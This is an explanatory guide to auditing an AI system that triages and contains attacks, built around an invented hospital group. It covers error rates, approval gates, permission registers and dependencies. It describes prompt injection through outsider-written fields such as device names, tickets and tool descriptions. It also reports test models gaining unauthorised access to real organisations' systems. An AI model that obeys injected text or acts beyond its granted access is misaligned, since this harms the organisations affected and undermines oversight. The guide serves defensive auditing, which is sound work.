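# How to audit an AI system used in cyber security: wrong recommendations, manipulation, human approval and loss of network access

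## What a security AI does and what an audit question must contain

A security AI is an AI system that classifies, summarises or responds to signs of attack on an organisation's computers. It does part of the work of a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for attacks and responds to them. Some systems only sort warnings into likely and unlikely attacks. Others write up an incident for a human analyst and recommend a response. Some can carry out the response themselves by cutting a computer off from the network, blocking an internet address or disabling an employee's account.

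An audit of a security AI examines whether the organisation has the system's risks under control, and the auditor must be independent of the people who built and run it. The auditor asks what happens when the system is wrong, whether attackers can manipulate it, which of its actions need a person's approval, and whether it fails safely when it loses access to the network or its model.

### One login, from log entry to containment

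Eastmere Hospitals is an invented group of four hospitals. Its SOC has nine analysts, two of whom are on duty at night. At 02:14 one Tuesday, someone signs in to Eastmere's email with a night pharmacist's username and password, from an IP address in a country where Eastmere has no staff. Forty minutes earlier, the same account signed in at a workstation in the hospital pharmacy.

The sign-in service records each event as a line in its log, a running record of what happened on a computer or service and when. Eastmere's machines write far more lines than nine people could read, so the lines go to a SIEM (security information and event management) platform, which collects logs from across the organisation and searches them for suspicious patterns. One of its rules compares the places and times of sign-ins. Because nobody can cross a continent in forty minutes, the rule raises an alert, which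 is a record of a possible attack for someone to judge.

The second source of information is EDR (endpoint detection and response), software that Eastmere runs on its laptops, workstations and servers. It records which programs run on a machine and can isolate that machine on command. On the pharmacy workstation, EDR recorded that at 01:50 the pharmacist opened an email attachment and a small script started. Neither fact proves much alone, but together they suggest a stolen password.

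Someone now has to decide whether to close the alert, investigate it or act on it, a decision called triage. Acting usually means containment, an action that limits an attack. Here, that would mean disabling the pharmacist's account, ending its open sessions and isolating the workstation.

AI can enter this chain at three places. The first is a classifier, a program that has learned from analysts' past verdicts to score each new alert. Eastmere's classifier gives this alert 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Alerts below 0.2 close automatically and the rest go to an analyst, so a person may never see an alert that is wrongly scored below 0.2. The second is a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to text. It receives the alert, the surrounding log lines and the EDR record, and returns a paragraph for the analyst that ends with a recommendation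 to disable the account. An analyst in a hurry may read only that paragraph. The third is an agent, a language model with tools attached so that its output becomes commands. Eastmere's agent can search the SIEM for more logs and call the function that disables accounts.

In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) describe AI that sifts large volumes of alerts and suggests actions during an attack. They add that some security teams are experimenting with several agents that identify attacks, act against them and check one another.

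The system can mishandle the 02:14 alert in two ways. The first is a wrongful closure, where the thief is real but the system closes the alert, perhaps because the pharmacist has signed in from abroad before. The thief can then continue undisturbed for the rest of the night. The second is a wrongful containment, where the system acts against a legitimate user, machine or service. Suppose the pharmacist was checking email on a phone whose privacy service routes traffic through another country, and the script was a harmless one that prints labels. If the system disables the account and isolates the workstation anyway, one person on shift cannot use the dispensing system.

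The other three questions arise in the same few minutes. Whoever signs in can choose some of the text that reaches the language model, such as the device name, and could include a sentence meant for the model. An analyst may or may not review the recommendation before the account is disabled. Eastmere's language model runs in a supplier's data centre, so if the internet link drops at 02:10, somebody should already have decided what happens to an alert that arrives four minutes later.

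### From a worry to a question with a failing answer

An auditor learns very little by asking "Is there human oversight?", because almost anyone who employs an analyst can truthfully say yes. Eastmere's head of security can say yes whether or not the agent could have disabled the pharmacist's account at 02:15 without anyone's agreement.

A usable audit question has four parts:

- a criterion, the rule against which the auditor compares what she finds, specific enough that a system could break it;
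- the evidence that would answer the question, named record by named record;
- a test, something the auditor does or watches that could come out badly;
- a failing answer, which she writes down before she runs the test.

People tend to skip the last part, which is deciding beforehand what counts as failure. An auditor who skips it will end up negotiating over whether the system failed, because almost any result seems explainable afterwards ("that was a misconfiguration, we have fixed it").

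For Eastmere, the question about oversight becomes this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The system disables no staff account and isolates no clinical computer until an on-duty analyst with the authority to do so has approved that action on that account or computer. |
| Evidence | The approval policy; the permissions of the account under which the agent runs; a list of every account disabled and computer isolated in the past 90 days, with the time of the action, the time of the approval and the approver's name. |
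| Test | The auditor signs in to a dummy staff account from a foreign address, so that the agent recommends disabling it. The analysts leave the request unanswered for thirty minutes. |
| Failing answer | The dummy account stops working; or any action on the list came before its approval or had none; or the agent's permissions let it disable accounts by a route that skips the approval step; or Eastmere cannot produce the records. |

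The word "until" in the criterion means that the approval step has to be an approval gate, a point at which an action cannot run until an authorised person approves it. An email sent to the analyst a minute after the account is disabled is a notification. Permissions are on the list because, if the agent's own credentials allow it to disable any account, a gate that exists only in its instructions depends on the agent following them. Missing records count as a failure even if the gate worked, because without them Eastmere could not know whether it had.

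This question still needs an answer even if, as Eastmere's managers might argue, an analyst can always switch the account back on. How quickly the analyst can do this deserves a separate question with its own test.

An analyst who approves every request within four seconds would still pass this test. The auditor therefore needs to ask separately whether approvers look at the evidence, and to use a different test to answer that question.

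The criterion itself may also be bad. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Given this risk, Eastmere might reasonably let the agent isolate an office laptop at once but make it wait for a person's approval before it touches a computer on a ward. Eastmere's management makes this decision. The auditor checks that practice matches the rule and reports the rule if it looks too weak for the harm at stake.

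### Where the four questions come from

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, is the usual starting point for the vocabulary. The most relevant chapter for an audit, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, lists the characteristics of a trustworthy AI system and takes most of its definitions from international standards.

NIST considers a system safe if, under defined conditions, it does not bring about "a state in which human life, health, property, or the environment is endangered". This definition does not require an attacker, so "safe" here does not mean "secure", as security people often assume. A wrongful containment that stops a pharmacy from dispensing is a safety failure even if every component worked as its maker intended. NIST's practical approaches to safety include testing in the setting where the system will be used, real-time monitoring, and the ability to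 shut a system down, change it or have a person intervene when it departs from what its operators expect. The audit questions about wrong recommendations and human approval both concern safety.

The definition includes the phrase "under defined conditions", so the auditor also has to define those conditions. Examples are a night shift with two analysts and an internet outage during an attack.

NIST's 2023 text covers two properties under the heading "Secure and resilient". A secure system maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through protections against unauthorised access and use. A resilient system withstands unexpected events and changes, or keeps its functions and structure through them, and can "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". The audit question about steering comes from security, and the question about a lost network or model comes from resilience.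 On steering, the text is dated. The concerns it calls common are adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a model misreads them), data poisoning, and theft of models or training data. The list does not include plain-language instructions that a language model may follow, such as the sentence in the device name.

NIST covers how often the system is wrong under another heading, "valid and reliable". It recommends measures such as false positive and false negative rates, on realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, and tells organisations to consider that some failures do more harm than others. The same passage quotes a standard definition of validation as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. That definition already includes a criterion and evidence, but the framework sets no pass mark. NIST leaves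 the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, so an auditor who wants to know how many wrongful closures a month are too many will have to get that number from Eastmere, or make Eastmere choose one.

The draft Cyber AI Profile deals more directly with security work. It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a catalogue of 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve, and adds considerations for securing AI systems ("Secure"), using AI for defence ("Defend") and resisting attackers who use AI ("Thwart"). Megas and colleagues propose a priority for each outcome, where 1 is high, 2 moderate and 3 "foundational". Four entries in the "Defend" column correspond to the auditor's four questions.

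| Question | Term in the AI Risk Management Framework | Entry in the draft Profile | Priority | Suggestion under "Defend" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens when it is wrong? | Safe; valid and reliable | RS.MA-04 | 2 | Review the AI's classifications of incidents; flag errors early and escalate them to human analysts |
| Can attackers steer it? | Secure | GV.OC-05 | 2 | Protect AI defence actions against manipulation, model drift and hallucination, with human checks and confidence thresholds |
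| Which actions need approval? | Safe | RS.MA-02 | 1 | Include human review and validation in incident response |
| Does it fail safely? | Resilient | PR.IR-03 | 1 | Set up resilience mechanisms such as automated failover to trusted model versions |

These entries help an auditor find topics, but they make poor criteria. "Include human review" restates the oversight question as an instruction, and Eastmere could satisfy it with the analyst who approves in four seconds. Confidence thresholds may help against honest errors, but they are a doubtful defence against manipulation if the confidence figure comes from the model the attacker is manipulating. Failover to a trusted model version helps only if Eastmere can still reach that version, and it may be unable to when the link to the supplier is down.

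Other entries suggest things an auditor can ask for. RS.AN-07 calls for preserving the logs, inputs, outputs and decision chains of AI systems, which is most of what an auditor needs to reconstruct the night of the foreign login. RS.MA-05 calls for defining in advance what would trigger the rollback of an AI component. RS.MI-01 calls for a way to rapidly remove the autonomy or privileges of a compromised agent. It has priority 3, which seems low for a hospital whose agent can isolate computers on wards. Megas and colleagues say that the ratings are subjective and that an organisation may need different ones.

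The Profile is still a preliminary draft. NIST published it on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026, and said at the time that it planned an initial public draft for 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the Profile's stability over time among the main themes of a January workshop on the text. Three working sessions followed in April and May. For the first, NIST (2026) circulated proposed changes to the Profile's elements and contents.

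In mid-November 2026, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still showed the status "Reviewing Comments" and listed no text later than the December draft. An auditor who cites an entry should therefore give the draft's date. The codes come from the Cybersecurity Framework and will probably stay the same, but the suggestions and priorities beside them could change. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports an executive order telling US agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".)

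### What binds whom

None of this NIST material is law. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the framework as "intended for voluntary use". NIST is also revising it. According to a notice added to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The definitions of "safe" and "resilient" don't involve those subjects, but a revision could still reword the definitions, so it is worth citing version 1.0 by number.

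Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) describes the draft Profile as voluntary for most organisations, with a reputational benefit for those that follow it. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* goes further and treats the nonbinding draft as an early sign of how regulators, auditors and plaintiffs may judge what counts as "reasonable" security. That is a prediction, and neither legal commentary cites a case. A voluntary document can also become binding in a more ordinary way, when a board adopts it as policy or a customer writes it into a contract. One of the auditor's first jobs is to find out whether Eastmere has done either, because a finding that Eastmere didn't follow its own policy is much stronger than a finding that it didn't follow a draft it never adopted.

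Two professional bodies publish guidance on auditing AI, though it does not bind the organisation under audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the international body for auditors who work inside organisations, publishes an *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework*, which deals largely with how the governing body, management and internal audit are each accountable for AI. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit information systems, publishes an *Artificial Intelligence Audit Toolkit*, a library of controls to check. Both bodies also have general professional standards, which bind auditors who hold their certifications. These standards govern how to conduct an audit (independence, sufficient evidence, documentation), but not what a security AI may do to a pharmacist's account. Government guidance is more specific about approval, in the Five Eyes agencies' document on agentic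 AI, and about loss of connection, in a separate document on AI in operational technology.

### Audit, product evaluation and penetration test

Eastmere's managers may feel they have already done all this, because they have the supplier's evaluation report and last spring they paid a firm to try to break in.

A product evaluation measures how well a product performs, generally on a fixed set of cases. An auditor examines the product as Eastmere runs it, with Eastmere's permissions and closing threshold of 0.2, and two tired people on the night shift. The supplier may have measured its classifier honestly on alerts from banks and software companies, but the result could still be a poor guide to its performance at a hospital where staff share workstations and sign in at all hours. The auditor can use the supplier's evaluation as evidence once she knows which cases and settings the supplier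 used.

In a penetration test, people with permission to attack a system try to get into it or take control of it. They can show that a weakness exists but not that none does, because they may miss one in the time that Eastmere paid for. The test also covers only attacks, and a technically secure system can still do harm through incorrect outputs or unsafe decisions, as MeriTalk says in its account of NIST's plans. For example, the agent can lock out a pharmacist whose phone sends its traffic through another country, even when there is no intruder. A penetration tester who found no way in would have no reason to report this.

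## Establishing what the system reads, what it can do and what it depends on

An auditor cannot test the approval gate on the pharmacist's account until she knows which accounts the agent can disable and which permission lets it do so. She therefore starts by listing everything the model reads, every action the system's accounts can perform, and every service the system needs in order to work. She builds these lists from captured data and exported settings, because Eastmere's architecture diagram shows the design intended when it was drawn, which may not match the current system. The diagram will still help her find the right people to ask.

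The lists cover more than the model. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) explains that engineers use the word "harness" for the software and settings around a language model that let it receive information, use tools and affect other systems. In an update on harnesses, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, argues that capability comes from the whole engineered system, not the model alone. If Eastmere's managers tell the auditor that a bank uses the same model, she learns almost nothing about what it can do at Eastmere.

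In guidance for cyber defenders, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says a poorly designed AI system can open new paths for attack through excessive system access, untrusted inputs and automated actions without safeguards. An auditor can use the lists of permissions and inputs to find out whether Eastmere has the first two problems.

### Eastmere in figures

Eastmere, the invented hospital group, has 6,000 computers. Its detection tools raise 1,000 alerts a day, of which 10 show real attacks. (A real hospital would have to estimate the number that show real attacks.) Two analysts handle alerts by day. At night, one of the two on duty handles alerts while the other looks after the network and the phones. With twelve-hour shifts, that comes to 36 hours of analyst time a day, or a little over two minutes per alert if the analysts handling alerts do nothing else.

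Because of this shortage, Eastmere bought a system that can act. Through the agent, the hosted language model (the one in the supplier's data centre) can close alerts, isolate computers and disable accounts. The supplier's product description refers specifically to "low-risk alerts", "office computers" and "staff accounts". If the classifier leaves an alert for the analysts, the agent can still close it before anyone opens it.

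### What the model reads

The input list has a row for every field that reaches the model. To fill it in, the auditor asks Eastmere to capture the complete text sent to the model for about twenty alerts of different kinds, then splits it into fields. If she only asked the engineers what the model reads, they would probably mention the alert and the logs but forget the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the notes from earlier cases.

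The auditor writes next to each field who can choose its content. She traces the field back to the person who picked the characters, because it is easy to name the program that wrote the record by mistake. For example, EDR wrote the log line about the pharmacist's attachment, but whoever sent the email chose the attachment's file name.

| Field | Where it comes from | Who can choose its content | Can an outsider? |
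|---|---|---|---|
| Device name | Sign-in service | Whoever signs in | Yes |
| Country of the IP address | Lookup service | The lookup supplier; whoever signs in can route traffic through another country | Only by picking a country |
| Attachment file name | EDR | The sender of the email | Yes |
| Job title | Staff directory | Human resources staff | No |
| Help-desk ticket | Ticketing system | Help-desk staff, and anyone who emails the help desk | Yes |
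| Tool descriptions | The agent's settings | The supplier of each tool | Yes, the supplier |
| Notes on earlier cases | The agent's memory | The model, using any of the fields above | Indirectly |

The last column matters because a language model cannot reliably separate the material it should analyse from the instructions it should follow. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that current models enforce no security boundary between the two. Any field that an outsider can fill with free text could therefore be used to steer the system. A country code is too short to hold a written instruction, though it can still mislead the model about where someone is.

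Eastmere's engineers had marked the help-desk ticket as internal because only staff use the ticketing system. They had forgotten that the help desk turns incoming emails into tickets. The notes on earlier cases are harder to judge, because if the model summarises an alert in March and reads its own summary in June, text written by an outsider may look like Eastmere's own records.

Tool suppliers also belong on the list. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. It adds that a tool with a two-way connection can send arbitrary instructions back to the model.

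The auditor can check the finished list with made-up tracer words. She emails one to the help desk from a private address, then signs in to a dummy account from a laptop named with another. She then searches the captured model inputs for both words. If a word sent from outside turns up in a field marked "staff only", the list is wrong. The words contain no instructions, so this test shows where outside text can travel but not whether the model would follow instructions in it.

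### What the system's accounts can do

The second list is the authority register, the auditor's list of every action the system can take, with the permission that allows it. An agent acts on other systems by signing in to them, and each of those systems has its own settings for what an account may do. The auditor works from those settings:

1. She finds every account, key and access token that the agent uses. She takes them from the agent's settings, then checks the sign-in records of the machines it runs on for any that the settings leave out.
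2. She watches the administrators of the identity service, the SIEM, EDR and the email system export the permissions of each account.
3. She expands every group and role until each line describes one action on one kind of target.
4. She notes the widest target, which gives the action's blast radius: how many people, machines and services it can affect.
5. She marks whether the product description mentions the action, and whether the agent currently has a tool that performs it.

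These are six rows from Eastmere's register.

| Action | Widest target | How the account got the permission | In the product description? | Does the agent have a tool for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close an alert | Any alert, however serious | Granted directly | Low-risk alerts only | Yes |
| Isolate a computer | All 6,000, including those on wards | Inherited from the analysts' group | Office computers only | Yes |
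| Disable an account | Every account, including the analysts' own | Comes with a shared service account | Staff accounts | Yes |
| Reset a password | Every account | Comes with the same shared account | No | No |
| Delete a detection rule | Every rule in the SIEM | Inherited from the analysts' group | No | No |
| Quarantine an email | Every mailbox | Granted in March for a new tool | No | Yes |

The product description lists three actions, but the register lists six. The term "staff accounts" is also too narrow, because the permission covers accounts that belong to software as well, such as the one the dispensing system uses to reach its database.

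The auditor should keep the two rows without a tool in the register but treat them as less urgent. Eastmere's supplier will object that the model cannot delete a detection rule if the harness gives it no function for doing so, whatever the account's permissions allow. That is true, but someone could add a tool tomorrow, and an attacker who stole the agent's credentials would not need one. A general-purpose tool, such as one that runs any script, could also use every permission the account has. An unused permission to delete detection rules is particularly bad because a deleted rule raises no alerts, so the attacks missed as a result would not appear in any count of wrongful closures.

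Microsoft tells organisations to restrict an agent's functions to the minimum its purpose requires, and warns of wider damage if they don't. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, describes an agent that sorts support tickets. It can read the queue, but can write only to routing and labels. Eastmere's agent does similar work but has permission to cut off every computer in four hospitals.

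The register also shows how far Eastmere has moved from official advice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The Directorate's notice of 24 July 2026 encourages the use of AI to improve cyber security, but recommends starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and widening an agent's privileges later (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Isolating a ward computer does not seem low-risk. The guidance doesn't bind Eastmere, and its managers may have good reasons for departing from it, as one person watches alerts at night, but the auditor should ask for a written record of those reasons.

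### How declared and actual authority come apart

Eastmere's agent could delete detection rules, although nobody had decided that it should. It needed to read EDR records, and the engineers who set it up arranged this the quickest way, by adding its account to the analysts' group. This also gave it the group's other permissions, including the one to delete rules. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list this kind of unintended role inheritance among the causes of excessive access, along with misconfiguration and permissions that were too broad from the start. Giving an agent an employee's access causes the same problem. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, says in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) that he would not want to give an agent his own privileges or roles.

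The agent got its permission to reset passwords from a shared service account, which is an account used by software rather than a person. Eastmere created the account years ago for the web page where staff reset forgotten passwords, and the agent now uses it to sign in to the identity service. Sharing the account also means the page can now disable accounts. The log records the account but not which program used it, so if a nurse loses access at 03:00, Eastmere can't tell from the log whether the agent or the password page was responsible.

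Thakker likewise told Help Net Security that agents look identical in the logs when they reach other systems through a shared credential. He would give an agent that works for the business its own identity. When an agent acts for one person, he would also attach that person's identity to each request and allow only actions that both the agent and the person are permitted to take. This is one practitioner's advice, given without measurements, but the six agencies also ask for each agent to have a separate identity with its own keys.

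A tool added after sign-off explains the email row. Eastmere's security committee approved the agent in November. In March an engineer connected a tool that quarantines suspicious emails. The change seemed small and obviously useful, and nobody went back to the committee. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an imagined company that checks its purchasing agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later compromises a low-risk tool connected to the agent, gains the agent's excessive privileges and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made the requests.

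The auditor should therefore compare the date of every tool and permission with the date of the last approval. She should also record tool versions, because a supplier can change what a tool does without changing its name. The agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions, and a register of agents that the organisation regularly compares with those running. At Eastmere, this comparison turns up an agent from last year's pilot that still signs in every night.

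An action may also still work after an administrator has withdrawn permission for it, because some systems check an account's permissions only when the agent starts. For this reason, and because people misread exports, the auditor asks for a live test of the most important entries. An Eastmere administrator gives a spare computer the same settings as a ward machine and sends the isolation command from the agent's account, without involving the model. If the computer loses its network connection, the agent has that authority. Asking the agent to isolate the machine would be a weaker test, since a refusal would only show how the model responded to one request.

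Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes tests in which the company's models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about had left the connection open. The models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, which shows that stating a restriction in a prompt does not enforce it.

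Good records can save the auditor time. The United Nations University suggests that harness documentation specify the available tools, the actions that need approval, the scope of credentials and how to switch to another model provider. If Eastmere has such a document, the auditor compares it with the exports line by line. The Australian Signals Directorate published separate guidance on agentic AI harnesses on 11 September 2026.

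### What the system depends on

The third list covers what must be running for the system to work. It needs at least five entries: the model provider, the telemetry (the records that computers and services send in), the identity service, the channel through which analysts approve actions, and the channel through which commands reach their targets. The auditor also asks what each of these depends on.

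| Dependency | At Eastmere | What it needs in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A language model in the supplier's data centre | Internet link |
| Telemetry | EDR records and sign-in logs, collected in the SIEM | Internet link, because EDR records pass through its supplier's cloud |
| Identity service | A cloud service that checks every sign-in, including the agent's | Internet link |
| Approval channel | A chat application in which the analyst approves or refuses | Internet link; identity service |
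| Action channel | The EDR supplier's cloud for isolating computers; the identity service for disabling accounts | Internet link; identity service |

All five things that might fail at Eastmere depend on one internet link, which the table would not show without its third column. If that link fails, analysts cannot sign in, so they cannot approve anything either.

Comparing this table with the authority register also shows that the agent can disable any account, including those of the analysts who approve its actions. At night, one wrongful containment could lock out the only person available to handle alerts and reverse the mistake.

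To find forgotten dependencies, the auditor asks for a week of firewall records from the machines that run the agent. Each outside address those machines contacted should match an entry on the list. At Eastmere, one address doesn't. It belongs to a company whose service matches IP addresses to countries. Without that service, the rule that caught the 02:14 login cannot compare locations.

She records the exact version of the model in use and who can change it. If the supplier can replace a hosted model without notice, last spring's test results may be for a model that Eastmere no longer runs.

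### Questions, evidence and failing answers

An unapproved permission fails even if the agent has never used it. The audit tests whether Eastmere's agent could delete a rule or reset a password, and whether anyone with the authority to decide had agreed to that. Managers may reply that the agent has never done either, and the logs may support this, although a shared account limits what they can show.

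| Question | Evidence | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| What text reaches the model, and who can write it? | Complete inputs for about twenty alerts of different kinds; the input list; the results of the tracer test | Eastmere cannot capture the inputs; or a tracer word from outside appears in a field marked "staff only" |
| What can the system's accounts do? | Dated permission exports from every system the agent signs in to, with groups and roles expanded | Eastmere offers the product description or the model's instructions instead; or the exports include an action that nobody approved |
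| Who else uses those accounts? | Sign-in records; a named owner for each account | A person or another program uses the agent's account; or nobody owns it |
| What has changed since sign-off? | The approval record; dated lists of tools, versions and permission changes; the register of agents | A tool or permission is newer than the last approval; or an agent missing from the register still signs in |
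| Do the stated limits hold? | A witnessed test with the agent's account on a spare computer and a dummy user | A command that the rules forbid works |
| What must be running, and what do those services share? | The dependency list; a week of firewall records; the supplier's terms on changing the model | The agent contacts an address that nobody can explain; Eastmere cannot name the model version in use; or the agent can disable the accounts of the people who approve its actions |

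## Measuring how often the system is wrong, and in which direction

The auditor has to count wrongful closures, where the system misses an attack, separately from wrongful containments, where it locks out staff. Eastmere's managers may tell her that the system is 98% accurate, but even if that figure is right, it doesn't show how many errors of each kind the system makes.

To measure wrongful closures, she needs the false negative rate, which is the share of real attacks that the system closes. A wrongful containment usually starts with a false flag, where the system marks a harmless alert as an attack. Eastmere loses a few minutes if an analyst checks the flag and dismisses it, but if the agent acts on it, a pharmacist can't sign in.

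Most alerts are harmless, so a system can have high accuracy (the share of all alerts it gets right) and still miss every attack. Of Eastmere's 1,000 alerts a day, 10 show real attacks. A program that closed every alert unread would be right about the other 990 and score 99%.

Published accuracy figures can also hide missed attacks. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested language models on security incidents. OpenAI's GPT-5 classified 35 alerts with 97.1% accuracy, but its only mistake was to dismiss one of the five real attacks, so it missed 20% of them. Five attacks are also too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, because a model that catches anywhere from 38% to 96% of attacks could plausibly have caught four of the five.

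Suppliers' figures can be harder to interpret. Rapid7 (2025), which sells security software, reports a "99.93% benign alert closure rate" for its triage tool. This could mean that the tool closes 99.93% of harmless alerts, or that 99.93% of the alerts it closes are harmless. Neither measures the share of attacks the tool misses. Under the second meaning, the program that closes every alert would score 99% at Eastmere, and 99.99% at a SOC where one alert in 10,000 shows an attack.

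Stellar Cyber, another supplier, claims 99.7% accuracy for its automatic triage. According to its press release, the tool analysed 138,475 alerts in trials and confidently dismissed 64% of them as false positives. The heading above these figures reads "64% of False Positives closed; 15% of True Positives escalated". Taken literally, the heading means that the tool failed to escalate 85% of real attacks, though the company presumably meant something else. The auditor should ask for the four counts behind any such percentage: attacks flagged, attacks closed, harmless alerts flagged and harmless alerts closed.

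### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose Eastmere's system catches 95% of attacks and flags 2% of harmless alerts. On an average day it produces these counts:

| | Real attacks | Harmless alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 19.8 | 29.3 |
| Closed | 0.5 | 970.2 | 970.7 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 29.3 flags, or about 32%, are right. The system misses one attack every two days, or about 180 a year. Its accuracy is 98.0%, one percentage point lower than that of the program that closes everything.

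The 32% surprises people because 2% sounds small, but it is 2% of 990 alerts. If *a* is the share of alerts that show attacks, *c* the share of attacks caught and *f* the share of harmless alerts flagged, then

share of flags that are right = *ca* / (*ca* + *f*(1 − *a*)).

Catching 99% of attacks would leave the share of correct flags almost unchanged, at 33%. Cutting false flags alone, from 2% to 1% of harmless alerts, would raise that share to 49%. If only one alert in 1,000 showed an attack, and the system's original error rates stayed the same, the share would fall to 4.5%.

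Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) presents it alongside measurements from a real SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to true attacks. At that SOC, a system with Eastmere's error rates would be right in about one of every 210 flags.

The auditor needs a written definition of an attack before she counts anything. In the same measurements, another 27% of those alerts came from attack attempts that did not lead to a compromise. If Eastmere counts failed attempts as attacks, its base rate and both of its error rates change. In a further 49%, the detection rule worked as its author intended, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. People often call these alerts false positives too.

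Eastmere also has to decide how many errors of each kind it will accept. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) argues that missed attacks and extra investigations do different amounts of harm, so a score that weighs them equally is a poor guide. To miss no more than one attack a week, the system would have to catch 98.6% of attacks. Analysts would need a little over three hours a day to check the 20 daily false flags, at ten minutes each. If the agent acted on all of them without a check, it would make 20 wrongful containments a day.

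These numbers need a human baseline, because overworked analysts miss attacks too. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a Ponemon Institute report in which the average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them. Crogl, which sells an AI product for SOCs, commissioned the report. If attacks were spread evenly across alerts, 63% of them would be among the alerts that nobody opened. Analysts try to open the most worrying alerts first, so the true share is probably lower. The auditor should ask what this share was at Eastmere before it bought the system.

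### What language-model triage removed in a simulation

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) followed whole attacks through a chain of detectors with a language model at the end. The data came from a simulator that was based on public descriptions of Google's computer systems and covered 200 people, 343 devices and 35 kinds of log. Canale planted 26 types of attack in it, including hijacked accounts and insiders copying data, along with harmless activity that looks similar. The simulator records which events belong to which attack, so Canale could count exactly what the model lost. He also compared the simulated activity with public datasets and ran parts of the chain on real logs.

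Detectors look for weak signs of trouble, and a scoring stage adds them up for each person or machine. It raises an alert when the total is high enough. The language model then receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background such as the person's role and usual working hours. It returns a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a list of the events it relied on. A "benign" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closes the alert.

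In one simulated period there were 73 attacks, and the scoring stage raised alerts for 39 of them. Canale tested two Google models as the triage stage. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to 2.7, and Gemini 4 cut them to 3.3, both reductions of about 90%. However, flash-lite also removed every alert for 17 of the 39 detected attacks (44%), and Gemini 4 did so for 12 (31%). Analysts would have seen a much shorter queue, with no sign that those attacks were missing.

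Two common quality checks would have missed this. Neither model cited an event that wasn't in the evidence, and when Canale repeated a run, each of the 169 alerts got the same verdict as before. Letting Gemini 4 search the logs itself reduced the lost attacks from 12 to 9 but raised false alarms to 9.3 a day.

The study is a single-author preprint that tests an architecture Canale had proposed in his own essay. Its simulated organisation has unusually complete logs and far more attacks than a real one, about 49 a day among 200 people. As a result, 57% of the alerts that reached triage were right, compared with 1% at Eastmere. The share of flags that are right therefore won't carry over to a hospital. The share of attacks lost should carry over better, though it still depends on how obvious the planted attacks were. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's detectors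 found the activity of a team playing the attackers only once, even when allowed 100 false alarms a day.

### Deciding first what the model may close

Canale's remedy is a deterministic policy, a set of fixed rules outside the model that determine what its output may cause. The simplest version lets the model close an alert only if the model's confidence is at least 0.9 and the scoring stage put the risk below 0.9. With flash-lite, this recovered 6 of the 17 lost attacks but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

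The complete version uses better detectors and sends rare, severe signs of attack straight to analysts, without calling the model. It does the same with alerts that have a risk of 0.9 or more. The model may close the remaining alerts, but only if its confidence is at least 0.9.

Canale ran this version on three simulated periods, or "worlds", containing 209 attacks. The detectors found 127 of them, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of the model's answers. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4's answers, and all of them reached analysts too. Gemini 4 also cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

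Losing none of 25 attacks is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that loses 11% of attacks would still do this about one time in twenty. After fixing the design, Canale generated three fresh worlds, in which the model lost four of the 128 attacks that the detectors had found.

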